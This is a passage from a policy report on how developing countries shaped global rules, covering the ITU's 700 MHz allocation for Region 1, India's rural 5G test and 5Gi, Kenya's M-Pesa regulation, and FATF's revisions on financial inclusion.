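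Arab and African states had wanted the 700 MHz band largely to share the Asian plan. After 2012 several of them proposed paired blocks of 40, 42 or the full 45 MHz, all too wide to avoid the overlap. This made sense for their own markets, because many African countries had older networks around 850 MHz that conflicted with the European plan. Without the European blocks, they could get 45 MHz in each direction from the full Asian plan or 30 MHz from a shortened one. A country that could use both bands would get more by combining the European plan with the shortened Asian one, for a total of 30 + 30 = 60 MHz in each direction.

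A 2016 paper by the same researchers, *The APT Frequency Arrangement in the 700 MHz*, counted 14 competing plans. A phone needs a filter called a duplexer to stop its own transmissions from drowning out the signal it receives, and at these frequencies one duplexer can handle a block of only about 30 to 35 MHz. The APT's 45 MHz blocks therefore required two. The first covers 703–733 and 758–788 MHz and stops 3 MHz short of the European plan. A phone with that one duplexer could use the 700 MHz band in Asia, Africa and Europe, and could also support the European 800 MHz band. Region 1 agreed on this shortened version in 2014.

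By then the governments and companies behind most of the conflicting proposals had withdrawn them. Elmoghazi and colleagues explain that Arab and African regulators had no manufacturers of their own and, unlike China, no market big enough to get foreign manufacturers to build a special phone. The companies could not decide alone either, since some of their plans would have cut into television channels below 694 MHz. A radio conference can allow phones to use a band by majority vote if it has to, but manufacturers must then be willing to make the phones.

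Europe compromised by accepting half of a plan that Asian and Pacific countries had drawn up, led by New Zealand and Australia. Interviewees in the 2016 study said that European governments agreed to the allocation partly because Arab and African countries might otherwise have bought Asian equipment built only to the Asian plan, which would have hurt European manufacturers. The Arab and African market was not large enough to dictate a design, but its governments could credibly threaten to choose another one. The delay to 2015 gave Europe time to prepare a plan that kept its companies in the market.

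### The dispute over interference

The technical conditions were also unsettled. A phone transmitting just above 703 MHz leaks a little power into the television channels below 694 MHz. A strict limit on this leakage protects viewers but makes phones more expensive, while a loose one may force households to fit filters to their televisions.

The APT's limit was −25 dBm for each 8 MHz television channel, or about three millionths of a watt. Some European broadcasters wanted −47 to −52 dBm, and Russia wanted −52 dBm, or preferably −56 dBm. Each drop of 10 on this scale cuts the power to a tenth, so −52 dBm allows about 500 times less power than −25 dBm.

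Elmoghazi and colleagues had written earlier that Arab and African influence was limited to general policy, because European experts did most of Region 1's technical studies. This time Cameroon, Kenya, Lesotho, South Africa and Zimbabwe ran their own simulations, which placed phones and televisions at random many times and estimated how often they would interfere. The five countries concluded that −25 dBm was suitable in cities, and five Arab states reached the same figure. In 2014, 30 African countries jointly proposed that figure to the study group, which may have been the first joint African proposal to any ITU radio study group.

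The resulting recommendation uses −25 dBm for phones on channels wider than 10 MHz and −42 dBm for narrower channels. CEPT had settled on −42 dBm to satisfy its broadcasters and could achieve it by keeping wider channels away from the edge of the band. Russia and Iran prevented consensus, although most countries at the meetings supported the text. The ITU's Radiocommunication Assembly approved it in 2015 after softening a phrase on how far it protected television. One African interviewee thought it absurd that Russia could oppose allocations in Africa, since "we can't cause interference to the Russians". Seeking consensus protects small countries from being outvoted, but it also lets distant countries delay them.

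### How much influence was it?

On the question of origin, the decision passes only in part, because late adopters made the proposal their own but did not start it alone. On the second question, the leading countries' opposition was open and well documented, but they objected mostly to the timing. Several European administrations were already considering moving the band to mobile use at the 2015 conference or the one after it, and before 2012 Europe had been preparing to put the matter on the 2015 agenda. Arab and African states probably brought the change forward by a few years at most. They also secured a settled allocation on an item that Europeans could have postponed again.

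The rule itself changed, and the EU later required its own members to use the band in the way CEPT had resisted. Few decisions meet the third part of the test so clearly. The benefit to Africans depends on how many governments have since cleared the band and how many operators have built networks in it.

### India's test for rural 5G

India took a different route, by changing what a 5G network had to be able to do. The ITU sets minimum performance requirements for each generation of mobile networks, and 3GPP or anyone else can then submit a design. If the design passes, the ITU recognises it as part of that generation (IMT-2020, in the case of 5G).

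Before 5G, none of the ITU's rural tests fitted Indian villages, according to Amuru, Kuchi and Klutto Milleth in *A Case for Large Cells for Affordable Rural Cellular Coverage*. In most developing countries, rural people use their phones on foot or indoors much more than in fast vehicles. In India, 85% of villages on the plains lie 2 to 3 km apart in every direction. A mast serving these villages needs long range and indoor coverage more than it needs to handle phones in fast vehicles.

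India's mobile operators began working on the problem through their trade association in August 2016, as TelecomTalk reported the following year. The government planned to run optical fibre to all 250,000 village councils, so a mast in the council's village could reach people in neighbouring villages about 3.5 km away. The operators took this idea to the telecoms ministry, the standards body TSDSI and several of the Indian Institutes of Technology. CEWiT, an Indian wireless research centre, ran the simulations. In 2017 an ITU working party meeting in Canada accepted the resulting test, called low-mobility large cell.

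The test places masts 6 km apart. In a regular triangular grid, no point is further from the nearest mast than the spacing divided by √3, or about 3.5 km here, which is the distance the operators had in mind. The ITU's other rural configurations for 5G place masts 1.73 km apart. Because the number of masts needed falls with the square of the spacing, a network built to the Indian layout needs about one-twelfth as many.

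A candidate has to reach a minimum average spectral efficiency, which ITU's *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interface(s)* (2017) defines as:

average spectral efficiency = total bits delivered to all users ÷ (time × bandwidth × number of transmission points)

The minimum is 3.3 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth to the phones and 1.6 from them. With a 10 MHz channel each way, a transmission point would have to deliver 33 megabits per second and receive 16, shared among all its users.

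A candidate could meet the large-cell test's average by serving people near the mast very well while those in outlying villages got little. For ordinary rural networks, the ITU also sets a minimum for the worst-served 5% of users, but it exempted the large-cell test from that requirement. The test was also harder in the draft of February 2017, which had masts 8 km apart. The results come from simulations, which the ITU says are not meant to describe how a network will perform once built.

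In a statement quoted by The 3G4G Blog (2021), TSDSI says several countries with similar needs supported the test, but it doesn't name them. The operators always meant to take the work to 3GPP as well, to keep phones cheap.

### What became of India's own 5G

TSDSI went further and wrote a variant of 5G called 5Gi, and presented it to an ITU meeting in Brazil in July 2019. IEEE ComSoc's *India’s TSDSI candidate IMT 2020 RIT with Low Mobility Large Cell (LMLC)* (2019) reproduces much of the technical description, which shows that 5Gi was built on 3GPP's radio design with a few changes.

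The most important change concerned the signal from the phone, which has far less power than a mast and so tends to limit the size of a cell. A radio signal has peaks well above its average strength, so the phone's amplifier must keep its average power below its maximum to handle them. TSDSI's smoother waveform had peaks 1.75 decibels above the average, compared with 5.8 for a common alternative. In principle, an amplifier with the same peak power could then transmit about 2.5 times as much power on average, and the signal would carry further.

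An Indian evaluation group, TCOE India, found that 5Gi met every ITU requirement, and the responsible ITU study group approved it in November 2020. But both of 3GPP's submissions passed the same evaluation, so India's test had not forced the leading companies to redesign their technology, and countries could get a network that passed it without using 5Gi.

Critics in India and abroad thought a second standard would do harm. Kashyap's *A Middle Ground* reports that India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a technical arm of the telecoms ministry, opposed 5Gi because it feared that equipment would not work together. The GSA, an association of equipment suppliers, had several discussions with the ministry about the benefits of a single standard. The 3G4G Blog's writer, who had worked on rural coverage, doubted that 5Gi was necessary. He wrote that ordinary cells easily reached 10 km and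 that small cells or relays could fill the gaps cheaply. His point about range is fair, but it is easier to reach a distant phone than to give a cluster of villages a fast connection.

In December 2021 TSDSI and 3GPP agreed to merge 5Gi with 3GPP's 5G standard, and they completed the merger in March 2022. 3GPP would amend its specification to support the smoother waveform, and TSDSI would stop updating 5Gi at the ITU and use the merged standard in India. 3GPP described its two amendments as clarifications, whereas TSDSI (2022) called the merger the first time that global wireless standards had included key Indian innovations. TSDSI has an obvious interest in the larger claim. But the merger put the waveform in a standard that any manufacturer could use, so it may do more for Indian villages than 5Gi would have done alone.

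The 5G test originated with India more clearly than the radio rule change did with the Arab and African states. India's own operators, officials and engineers identified the problem, proposed the test and did the studies. It is less clear that India overcame opposition. The leading companies had not planned a test for Indian villages, but the record shows no determined resistance to it, perhaps because their own designs could pass. They did resist 5Gi, which would have put them at a disadvantage, and India gave it up in exchange for the amendments.

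The ITU did change its 5G requirements, and 3GPP had to meet them like everyone else. India's Department of Telecommunications cites the test as a contribution to world standards in its *Bharat 6G Vision Statement*. The test may not carry over to 6G. In February 2026 an ITU working party agreed draft 6G requirements, which its parent study group was due to consider in December. According to Lee's *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization*, the draft requires a candidate to be evaluated in at least one of three configurations, A, B or C, and encourages evaluation in a fourth, D. If the large-cell test is among the four, a 6G design could qualify without passing it.

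## How Kenya's mobile money rules were made and spread

Kenya had no law on phone payments when Safaricom approached the Central Bank of Kenya about M-Pesa in August 2006. The bank could set its own conditions for a service that few regulators had ever dealt with, whereas the African states that wanted the 700 MHz band had to change a treaty that other countries already relied on. The bank let M-Pesa launch within about six months, and several other African countries adopted its approach. People often cite Kenya as proof that a late adopter can lead.

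### Where M-Pesa came from

M-Pesa began as a project of the British phone company Vodafone, which owned about 40% of Kenya's Safaricom. In 2003, Vodafone won a grant from DFID, Britain's aid department, for a service that would let small-business owners repay microfinance loans by text message (UKCDR, *Supporting Technological Innovation to Improve Financial Inclusion*). DFID put in £910,000 and Vodafone £990,000, according to DFID's *Talking technology with my mum* (2013). Hughes and Lonie (2007), who worked on the project at Vodafone, wrote in *M-PESA* that the public money helped cover the risk of the investment.

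A pilot began in 2005 in Thika, north-east of Nairobi, but Vodafone struggled to connect the service to the lenders' systems. The team dropped the loans and focused on sending money from the cities to relatives in the countryside, which Kenyans already did. In a national survey in 2006, 58% of those who transferred money within Kenya had sent it with a relative or friend, and 27% had used a bus or minibus company. Only 19% of Kenyans had a bank account, but 27% owned a phone and another 27% could use a relative's or friend's. One in five had already sent airtime from one phone to another. These figures come from *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study prepared with the Central Bank of Kenya by the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from developing countries.

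### What the central bank asked

Safaricom and Vodafone showed a prototype to a team from the central bank's supervision, legal, payments and research departments. The team was concerned about whether M-Pesa was a bank, whether criminals could launder money through it, and whether the technology was reliable. In September 2006 the central bank asked for more information, and in December Safaricom replied with a detailed plan for controlling the risks.

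The legal question mattered most, because only licensed banks could do banking business. Kenya's Banking Act defined that business as taking deposits from the public, running current accounts with cheques, and lending or investing the money at the bank's own risk. In January 2007 the central bank's lawyers concluded that M-Pesa would not be banking, for three reasons:

- Customers would swap cash for electronic money of the same value, which stayed under their control, so they were not handing over a sum on terms for its repayment.
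- Safaricom would not lend the money or use it in its business.
- Customers would earn no interest on their balances, and Safaricom would earn none on the pooled funds.

The argument about lending is the strongest. Banks need close supervision largely because they lend out money that depositors can ask for at any time, which Safaricom would not do. The argument about repayment is weaker, because a customer can exchange her balance for cash at an agent whenever she likes, which looks much like a deposit repayable on demand. The lawyers also needed this argument, because a separate section of the Act barred companies without a licence from taking deposits at all.

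Kenya had no general law against money laundering until 2009, and the central bank's guidelines on the subject applied only to banks. Safaricom therefore set up a voluntary programme of identity checks, agent training and transaction monitoring that drew on the international anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

Safaricom brought in Consult Hyperion, a British payments consultancy, to test M-Pesa's technology. The firm examined the encryption on the phones' SIM cards, the servers, the backups and the records of each transaction, and M-Pesa passed. But the Alliance for Financial Inclusion also credits Consult Hyperion with developing the software, in which case the firm was checking its own work. UKCDR names a different British company, Sagentia, as the developer.

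The central bank had a general power to oversee payment systems, but nobody had tested whether this covered companies that were not banks. It decided that it had no clear authority to stop M-Pesa, and it also wanted more Kenyans to have financial services. At first it planned only to tell Safaricom that a future payments law would apply to the service. Safaricom, backed by Vodafone's large investment, pressed for more certainty, and in February 2007 the acting governor agreed to issue a letter of no objection. With such a letter, a regulator undertakes not to stop a service if the company keeps to certain conditions. Safaricom had to:

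- protect customers against fraud, loss of money and loss of privacy;
- guard against money laundering;
- keep proper records and supply them to the authorities;
- obey existing laws in its dealings with agents and customers.

M-Pesa launched the following month. *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya*, by Brian Muthiora of the GSMA (2015), describes the letter as a full set of rules on safety and conduct, but the central bank describes it as a short letter with a few basic conditions. Much of the regulation took place in later meetings, because Safaricom asked for approval before each new service and sent in figures every month.

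### How customers' money is protected

Kenya adapted the trust, an old device from English common law in which one party holds property for the benefit of others. An independent trustee uses ordinary bank accounts to hold the cash that backs M-Pesa balances. In the example below, two agents join the service and a daughter sends KSh 1,000 to her mother. The example leaves out fees, and all amounts are in Kenyan shillings.

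| Step | Trust account | Agent A's e-money | Daughter's e-money | Mother's e-money | Agent B's e-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent pays in 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Daughter gives agent A 1,000 in cash | 20,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Daughter sends 1,000 by phone | 20,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Mother collects 1,000 in cash from agent B | 20,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 11,000 |

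The total e-money always equals the balance in the trust account, and Safaricom checks this every day. Safaricom cannot spend the money in the trust account, and its creditors cannot claim it if the company goes bankrupt. Agents buy their e-money in advance, so Safaricom doesn't lend to them.

Agent B now has 1,000 less in cash and must fetch more from a bank before it can serve many more customers. Such cash shortages were a routine problem. In a September 2008 survey of more than 3,000 customers, over 80% were happy with M-Pesa, but many complained that agents ran out of cash. Banks also complained about the cost of supplying their remote branches with notes for the agents.

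Customers could still lose money if a bank holding the trust's funds failed. As the fund grew, the trustee spread it across several banks. In 2015, Muthiora still thought Kenya had done too little about this risk, because it had not extended deposit insurance to mobile money balances.

Limits on transactions made M-Pesa less useful to criminals and less like a bank account. Early customers could send up to KSh 35,000 (about $450) at a time and KSh 50,000 (about $650) a day, and their balances were capped. The average transfer was about $25, so most people never came near the limits. Safaricom also reported how much money had gone untouched for 30, 60 and 90 days, so the central bank could see whether people were using M-Pesa for savings.

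### The banks object, and a law follows

M-Pesa grew from 175,000 customers in June 2007 to 4.5 million active customers in November 2008. Kenya's banks argued that Safaricom was taking deposits without a licence and could use agents when banks could not. Zain, the second-largest phone company, complained that the central bank favoured Safaricom and was delaying Zain's application. Zain's complaint was at least plausible, since the Kenyan state had owned most of Safaricom until it sold shares to the public earlier in 2008.

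In December 2008 the acting finance minister, John Michuki, ordered an audit of M-Pesa, saying "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well." The central bank found that only about 60,000 of 4 million accounts had been inactive for more than 30 days, which suggested that few people used them for long-term savings. In 2008 M-Pesa carried about 40% of the transactions in Kenya's four main payment systems but less than 1% of their value, so a breakdown would have hurt many people without threatening the banks. In January 2009 the government publicly cleared the service.

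Kenya was slow to legislate for mobile money. Parliament passed a law against money laundering in 2009 that covered mobile money companies, and in 2010 the central bank issued guidelines that let banks use agents too. Parliament passed the National Payment System Act in 2011, but it took effect only in 2014, and the detailed regulations followed that August. By then M-Pesa had been running for more than seven years, and Kenyans had over 26 million mobile money accounts.

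The regulations made existing practice law, including the trust account and the ban on lending customers' money. They also gave customers a right to complain and banned contracts that tied an agent to one company. They allowed but did not require companies to connect their services so that customers of one could pay customers of another.

Legal scholar Nwanneka Ezechukwu (2021) calls this approach "test and learn" in *Regulating Innovation for Financial Inclusion*. A regulator studies a service as it runs and writes the law once it understands the risks. Ezechukwu warns that this works best when few companies want special treatment, since each arrangement takes up officials' time. It also favours the first company to enter the market. In Kenya, Safaricom became dominant, which left customers with less choice.

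### How the rules travelled

The central bank used the same letter as a template for Safaricom's rivals, starting with Zain's service in February 2009. According to Muthiora, companies elsewhere in the region launched services under similar letters, and Rwanda, Tanzania and, to a lesser extent, Uganda took an approach like Kenya's.

The anthropologist Bill Maurer, who had studied mobile money since 2007, argued in *Mobile Money Regulation* (2011) that countries of the global South were developing the rules in conversation with one another, and that the traditional centres of financial regulation were not dictating them. In his account, regulators first made identity checks proportionate to risk, so people sending small sums needed less paperwork. They also allowed companies other than banks to issue e-money or accept deposits, and licensed payment systems that ran over phone networks. A period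 of closer scrutiny was beginning when he wrote. Countries took these steps at different times, so Kenya was one contributor among several.

Regulators often learned from each other in person. In 2011 officials from the central bank shared by eight West African states visited the central banks of Kenya and the Philippines, and then revised their rules on e-money and agents. Namibia developed its rules that year with a grant for exchanging knowledge with other regulators. Both examples come from the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Policy Model for E-Money* (2019), which sets out what its members consider good practice.

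Much of the model resembles Kenya's system. Companies should hold funds equal to 100% of the e-money they issue, in trust and separate from their own money. Regulators may let a service start with either a licence or a letter of no objection. The model also includes requirements that Kenya began without, such as minimum capital for the company and deposit insurance for customers. Its examples of members' reforms rely on what the members chose to report, so they are evidence that regulators used the network but not of how much it changed their decisions.

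Southern regulators supplied much of the content of the rules, but organisations in rich countries helped to spread them and partly funded the regulators' exchanges. In 2009 the phone industry organised a summit in Barcelona with help from the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, British aid officials and CGAP, a World Bank-based group that works on financial services for the poor (Dolan, *Accelerating the Development of Mobile Money Ecosystems*, 2009). In 2010 the Gates Foundation funded the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, and Germany's aid agency ran it. In 2013 the industry published its own advice to regulators, GSMA's *Mobile Money Enabling Regulatory Solutions*. Maurer also noted, in *Regulation as Retrospective Ethnography*, that aid agencies were trying to speed up the spread of mobile money worldwide after seeing M-Pesa's success, and that American aid officials and the Gates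 Foundation were offering incentives for it in Haiti.

### Ghana and Nigeria

Ghana and Nigeria wrote formal rules for mobile money before they had much experience of it, and neither let phone companies run the service.

| | Kenya | Ghana | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rules | 2007, letter of no objection | 2008 guidelines | 2009 framework |
| Who could lead a service | A phone company | Banks only | Banks and other licensed companies, but no phone companies |
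| Use | 59% of adults active monthly (2014) | 9% had an account (2013) | 1.3% had ever registered or used it (2016) |
| When phone companies could get their own licences | From the start | 2015 | 2018, through subsidiaries |

Ghana required each service to involve at least three banks and banned exclusive partnerships. The Bank of Ghana hoped this would create the world's first mobile money system in which customers of every company could pay each other. *Regulating on the Frontier* (Sawyer and Welch, 2018) describes what went wrong. By 2011 three phone companies had signed up 12 banks and nearly 3 million customers, but few were active. In 2013 MTN, the largest phone company, had 3 million mobile money subscribers, who together made only 1.5 million transactions a month.

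The rule on partnerships gave banks little reason to invest. If three banks shared a service equally and one spent 90,000 cedis on training agents, that bank would get only a third of the benefit. Many banks also preferred richer customers. The phone companies did invest but could not lead the service. The central bank's head of banking supervision said the banks "hold the power but they're not very interested."

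CGAP suggested a review to the Bank of Ghana in 2011 and ran workshops where banks and phone companies commented on drafts. Bank of Ghana officials visited Kenya to study M-Pesa and came back recommending a new type of institution that could issue e-money without being a bank. Some senior colleagues still wanted banks in charge, and the discussions took years. The 2015 guidelines let phone companies apply for licences. The draft also let people with little identification open small accounts, with a maximum balance of 1,000 cedis and a daily limit of 300. This mattered because a 2010 survey had found that 90% of Ghanaians without a bank account couldn't produce the documents needed to open one.

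World Bank surveys found that 13% of Ghanaian adults had a mobile money account in 2014 and 39% had one in 2017. Phone ownership and advertising may have contributed to the rise, but its timing is consistent with the complaint about the old rules.

Nigeria's central bank kept phone companies out of mobile money, except to supply the network, because it thought they lacked experience of financial regulation and might endanger the financial system. By 2014 it had licensed 21 other providers, according to Ezechukwu, but many of the non-banks lacked the money to build a network of agents, and customers didn't know their brands. In 2015 the central bank let phone companies share their agents with licensed providers. In 2018 it created "payment service banks", which can take deposits and make payments but cannot lend, and allowed phone companies to own them. MTN and Airtel, the two largest operators,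 began offering services through such banks in 2022. By then OPay and other independent companies were growing quickly under the older licences, so excluding phone companies delayed mobile payments in Nigeria but did not prevent them.

### Do permissive rules cause growth?

Kenya and Ghana differed in more than their regulations. In a follow-up to Hughes and Lonie's article in the journal *Innovations*, Omwansa credits much of M-Pesa's success to the local phone and banking markets. Safaricom's size probably helped, because people sending money want a service their relatives already use.

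Comparisons across more countries support the same conclusion. Ezechukwu reports a 2015 study by David Evans and Alexis Pirchio of 22 developing countries. Mobile money grew explosively in eight of them and failed to take off in another eight. Seven of the eight countries where it failed required banks to lead or play a large part. Phone companies led mobile money in all the successful countries except Bangladesh, where the bank-sponsored bKash had the support of the main phone companies.

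Masoetsa, Thamae and Sekantsi (2025) tested the link statistically in *The impact of regulation on the spread and growth of mobile money*, using data on 16 sub-Saharan countries from 2011 to 2018. Their fixed-effects model in effect compares each country with itself in other years, so features that don't change over time, such as geography, cannot explain the results. More enabling rules went with wider spread and faster growth of mobile money. Rules on authorisation and identity checks mattered for spread, while growth depended more on consumer protection and on the environment for infrastructure and investment.

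With 16 countries and eight years, the study has at most 128 observations, and the direction of cause is uncertain. A government may relax its rules because a popular service already exists and its owner is lobbying for change. Measuring how "enabling" a rule is also takes judgement. The study's four categories are among the six in the GSMA's *The Mobile Money Regulatory Index 2018* (2019), and the GSMA represents the companies that benefit from looser rules. The evidence supports the view that shutting phone companies out was usually a mistake in the early years, but it doesn't show that the least regulation is best, and the finding on consumer protection suggests otherwise.

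### Mobile money in 2025

People and businesses moved $2.1 trillion through mobile money in 2025, 23% more than the year before. The industry took 20 years to reach $1 trillion a year and four more to double that, according to the GSMA's annual survey, *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026).

| | Registered accounts | Active in the past 30 days | Value of transactions |
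|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2.3 billion | 593 million | $2.1 trillion |
| Africa | 1.2 billion (52%) | 347 million (59%) | $1.4 trillion (66%) |
| East Africa | 537 million | 193 million | $806 billion |
| West Africa | 517 million | 104 million | $498 billion |

Only about a quarter of registered accounts are active in a given month, and one person can have several. West Africa has almost as many accounts as East Africa but only about half as many active ones. The total value also counts the same money more than once. If someone pays in $10, sends it to a cousin and the cousin withdraws it, the industry records $30 of transactions. Even so, Africa's share is remarkable for a continent with little weight in most other technologies.

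### Was Kenya a latecomer?

Kenya was late to mobile phones but early to mobile money, where only the Philippines was clearly ahead of it. The Philippine phone company Smart launched a service with a bank in 2001, and its rival Globe followed with GCash in 2004. The Philippine central bank issued e-money regulations in 2009, five years before Kenya issued its own. West African officials had good reason to tour both countries in 2011.

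Some of the ideas behind Kenya's rules were older. The European Union had let non-banks issue e-money since 2000 if they fully backed it with safe assets, and Kenya's trust account did much the same using English law. M-Pesa itself was partly British, since Vodafone had the experience and capital and British taxpayers shared the risk. This supports Comin's doubts about leapfrogging.

Vodafone and DFID had planned M-Pesa as a service for repaying loans, but it grew large because Kenyan families wanted a way to send money home. Kenyan officials let a phone company run it, when Ghana and Nigeria were choosing differently, and defended that decision against Kenya's banks. Because M-Pesa grew so fast, they also learned more than other regulators about agents, dormant accounts and customers' complaints.

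Being late helped Kenya in one respect. Its lack of bank branches left millions of people without a good way to send money, and M-Pesa filled that gap in the way Gerschenkron described. But Ghana and Nigeria also had large unbanked populations, and mobile money grew slowly there. Kenya's experience is therefore evidence that a poor country can influence rules when it adopts a particular service early and has many users, but weaker evidence that it can do so after other countries have gone first.

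Tanzania and Ghana both drew on Kenya's model but changed what happens to the interest that banks pay on the pooled funds. Kenya's 2014 regulations forbid companies to pay interest to customers, and income from the trust that holds the funds may go to charity. In February 2014 Tanzania became the first country to require that companies use the interest for customers' benefit, and that year the phone company Tigo announced that it would share out $8.7 million. Ghana's 2015 guidelines went further and required companies to pay customers at least 80% of the interest, after charges. By then, Sawyer and Welch report, Liberia, India and Malawi were considering or drafting similar rules.

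## How far mobile money changed international finance rules

Kenya could decide for itself to let a phone company hold people's money, but it had less freedom over identity checks on customers, because the standards for those came from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 countries set up FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. Its 40 Recommendations cover what banks and payment companies must know about their customers, which transactions they must report, and how police and regulators cooperate across borders.

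### How the standards bind countries that did not write them

The Recommendations are not a treaty, and no court enforces them. FATF lists 38 countries and territories as members, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in 2023. South Africa is the only African member. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the Recommendations, most of them through nine regional bodies. Kenya belongs to the body for eastern and southern Africa, and Nigeria belongs to the one for West Africa. Central African countries have their own, and North African countries share one with the Middle East. The regional bodies send delegations to FATF's meetings, but FATF's members decide what the Recommendations contain.

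FATF and the regional bodies check compliance in four stages:

1. Officials from other countries compare a country's laws with the Recommendations and visit to see how well the system works. This is called a mutual evaluation.
2. FATF or the regional body adopts the report. In the current round, the country also receives a list of reforms to complete within three years.
3. If the weaknesses are serious and the country does not fix them during a period of observation, FATF can put it on the "grey list". The country then commits to an action plan with deadlines.
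4. FATF puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks all countries to treat them as high-risk. In October 2026 these were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

A FATF listing carries no fine and hurts a country mainly through the reaction of foreign banks. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that, after the October 2026 update, the US Treasury told American banks to consider FATF's position on each listed country when reviewing their own policies. A New York bank that moves dollars for a Kenyan bank may then ask more questions, charge more or close the account. Banks call this last response "de-risking".

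FATF put Nigeria on the grey list in 2023 and Kenya in 2024. One weakness it found in both countries was that government agencies did not work together, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria and Kenya Have a Money Laundering Problem* (2026). Nigeria came off the list in October 2025. According to Njaaga's *Kenya seeks EU support to exit financial crime watchlists*, Kenya was still on it in November 2026, after dealing with 13 of 21 deficiencies, and President William Ruto was asking the European Union for help to leave both FATF's list and the EU's own list of high-risk countries. South Africa spent more than two years on the grey list despite being a FATF member.

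### A customer without papers

Suppose a woman sells vegetables in an informal settlement in Lagos. She has no passport or driving licence, and the electricity bill for her room is in her landlord's name. Under FATF's Recommendation 10, a bank must identify its customers and check their identity against reliable, independent evidence. FATF did not require a utility bill, but many regulators and banks did, because they had never been criticised for asking for too many documents. The bank turns her away, so she keeps her savings in cash and sends money to her mother with a bus driver. The police cannot trace the savings or the transfers.

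Tiered accounts are the usual answer. A customer with few documents can open an account with low limits, and the limits rise as she proves more about herself. Ghana's small accounts of 2015 worked this way, and Nigeria's central bank had introduced three levels in 2013:

| Level | What the customer provides | Highest balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name, address, date of birth and photograph, without supporting documents | 200,000 naira (about $1,270 at the time) |
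| 2 | The same details, which the bank checks against official databases | 400,000 naira |
| 3 | Full identity documents and proof of address | No limit |

The vegetable seller might never reach the balance limit on a level 1 account, but a criminal would need nearly 800 of these accounts to hold $1 million, and daily transfer limits would slow him further.

Tiers do not stop criminals from paying poor people to lend out their accounts, and a terrorist attack may cost very little. CGAP raised the question of terrorism in *FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance* (2025). FATF holds that small transactions can finance terrorism, but it has not made clear whether they are less risky than large ones. That gives a cautious regulator reason to check every customer fully. In December 2023, ten months after FATF listed Nigeria, the country's central bank ordered customers to link even level 1 accounts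 to a national identity or bank verification number. Fraud was also growing, so the timing does not prove that the listing caused the change.

### From guidance to a binding rule

Until 2009, FATF's members mostly saw access to finance and the fight against crime as separate or conflicting goals. That year the Dutch official who held FATF's rotating presidency took up the argument that the two support each other because, unlike cash, accounts leave records that investigators can follow. CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized* calls the idea novel for its time.

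In June 2011 FATF adopted its first guidance on financial inclusion, meaning people's access to formal financial services. According to FATF (2025), the guidance identified financial exclusion as an important money-laundering and terrorist-financing risk in itself. The guidance was not binding. It collected examples from rich and poor countries of how to apply FATF's standards, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025). FATF revised the guidance in 2013, 2017 and 2025.

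FATF also rewrote the Recommendations in February 2012, with a stronger "risk-based approach" at their centre. Countries were to apply stricter checks where risk was high and could allow simpler ones where it was low. Winn (2013), in *Governance of Global Mobile Money Networks*, saw this as an attempt to address complaints that the older rules had kept mobile money from reaching the poor. Winn added that people in developing countries may feel that outsiders dictate these rules, whereas they see the safety of a payment system as their own regulator's business.

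The main channel for such complaints was the Alliance for Financial Inclusion (AFI), whose policy model for e-money resembles Kenya's system. AFI began in 2008 as a donor-funded project based in Bangkok, and in 2016 it became an independent, member-owned organisation based in Kuala Lumpur. It told the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, that it now has close to 90 member institutions from more than 80 developing countries (Alliance for Financial Inclusion, 2026).

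Before the 2012 revision, AFI, which then had members in more than 60 countries, sent comments to FATF. In 2014 AFI formed a committee of seven senior officials to deal with FATF and other global standard-setters. They came from Mexico, Malaysia, Kenya, Malawi, Paraguay, Russia and Bangladesh, and the Kenyan was a deputy governor of the central bank that had approved M-Pesa. That October the committee presented a paper to the heads of the standard-setting bodies in Basel. The committee described the difficulty of matching identity checks to risk in poor countries, and asked for discussion of de-risking by international banks.

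In *AFI's Peer Learning Program with the Global Standard-Setting Bodies (SSBs)* (2015), the Alliance for Financial Inclusion (AFI) credits the paper with helping to align FATF's position with the Basel Committee's. This is AFI's account of its own success, and it does not identify any sentence in a standard that changed as a result.

Permission to use simpler checks was not enough. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, offered to show FATF cases in which regulators had investigated or penalised its members for using alternative checks. In other cases the rules allowed simpler checks but officials did not encourage them. FATF's 2021 review of unintended harms found that countries that misapplied the risk-based approach could exclude people from finance, cut off customers and restrict charities.

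FATF opened a consultation on new wording in October 2024. The aim, according to FATF's *Public Consultation on AML/CFT and Financial Inclusion* (2024), was to give countries, supervisors and financial companies more confidence to use simpler checks. It received more than 140 responses, and in February 2025 its members changed Recommendation 1 and the notes that explain how to apply it:

| | Before | Since February 2025 |
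|---|---|---|
| Principle | Measures "commensurate" with the risk | Measures "proportionate" to the risk |
| Simpler checks where risk is lower | Countries could allow them | Countries must allow and encourage them |
| Supervisors | Review companies' assessments of risk | Also take account of how companies reduce the risk, so that they do not do more than it calls for |
| Customers whom the company does not meet in person | An example of potentially higher risk | An example only where the company lacks suitable safeguards |

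FATF defines a proportionate measure as one that matches the identified risk and effectively reduces it. It chose the word partly because people who work on financial inclusion already used it. The new duty to allow and encourage simpler checks matters more than the new word. Assessors can now criticise a country that makes every customer produce full documents, whereas before, mainly permissive regulators had to justify themselves.

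In June 2025 FATF adopted more than 140 pages of new guidance to go with the rule. Inclusion now means active use of suitable services as well as access to them, so an account with limits too low to be useful no longer counts as success. FATF advises that when two measures would both control a risk, the less burdensome one is typically the better choice. This may be the most helpful sentence FATF has adopted for the vegetable seller, but it is in the guidance and not in the Recommendations. FATF's standards still require companies to exclude some people, for instance when they cannot complete the checks or when UN sanctions apply.

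### Guests and observers

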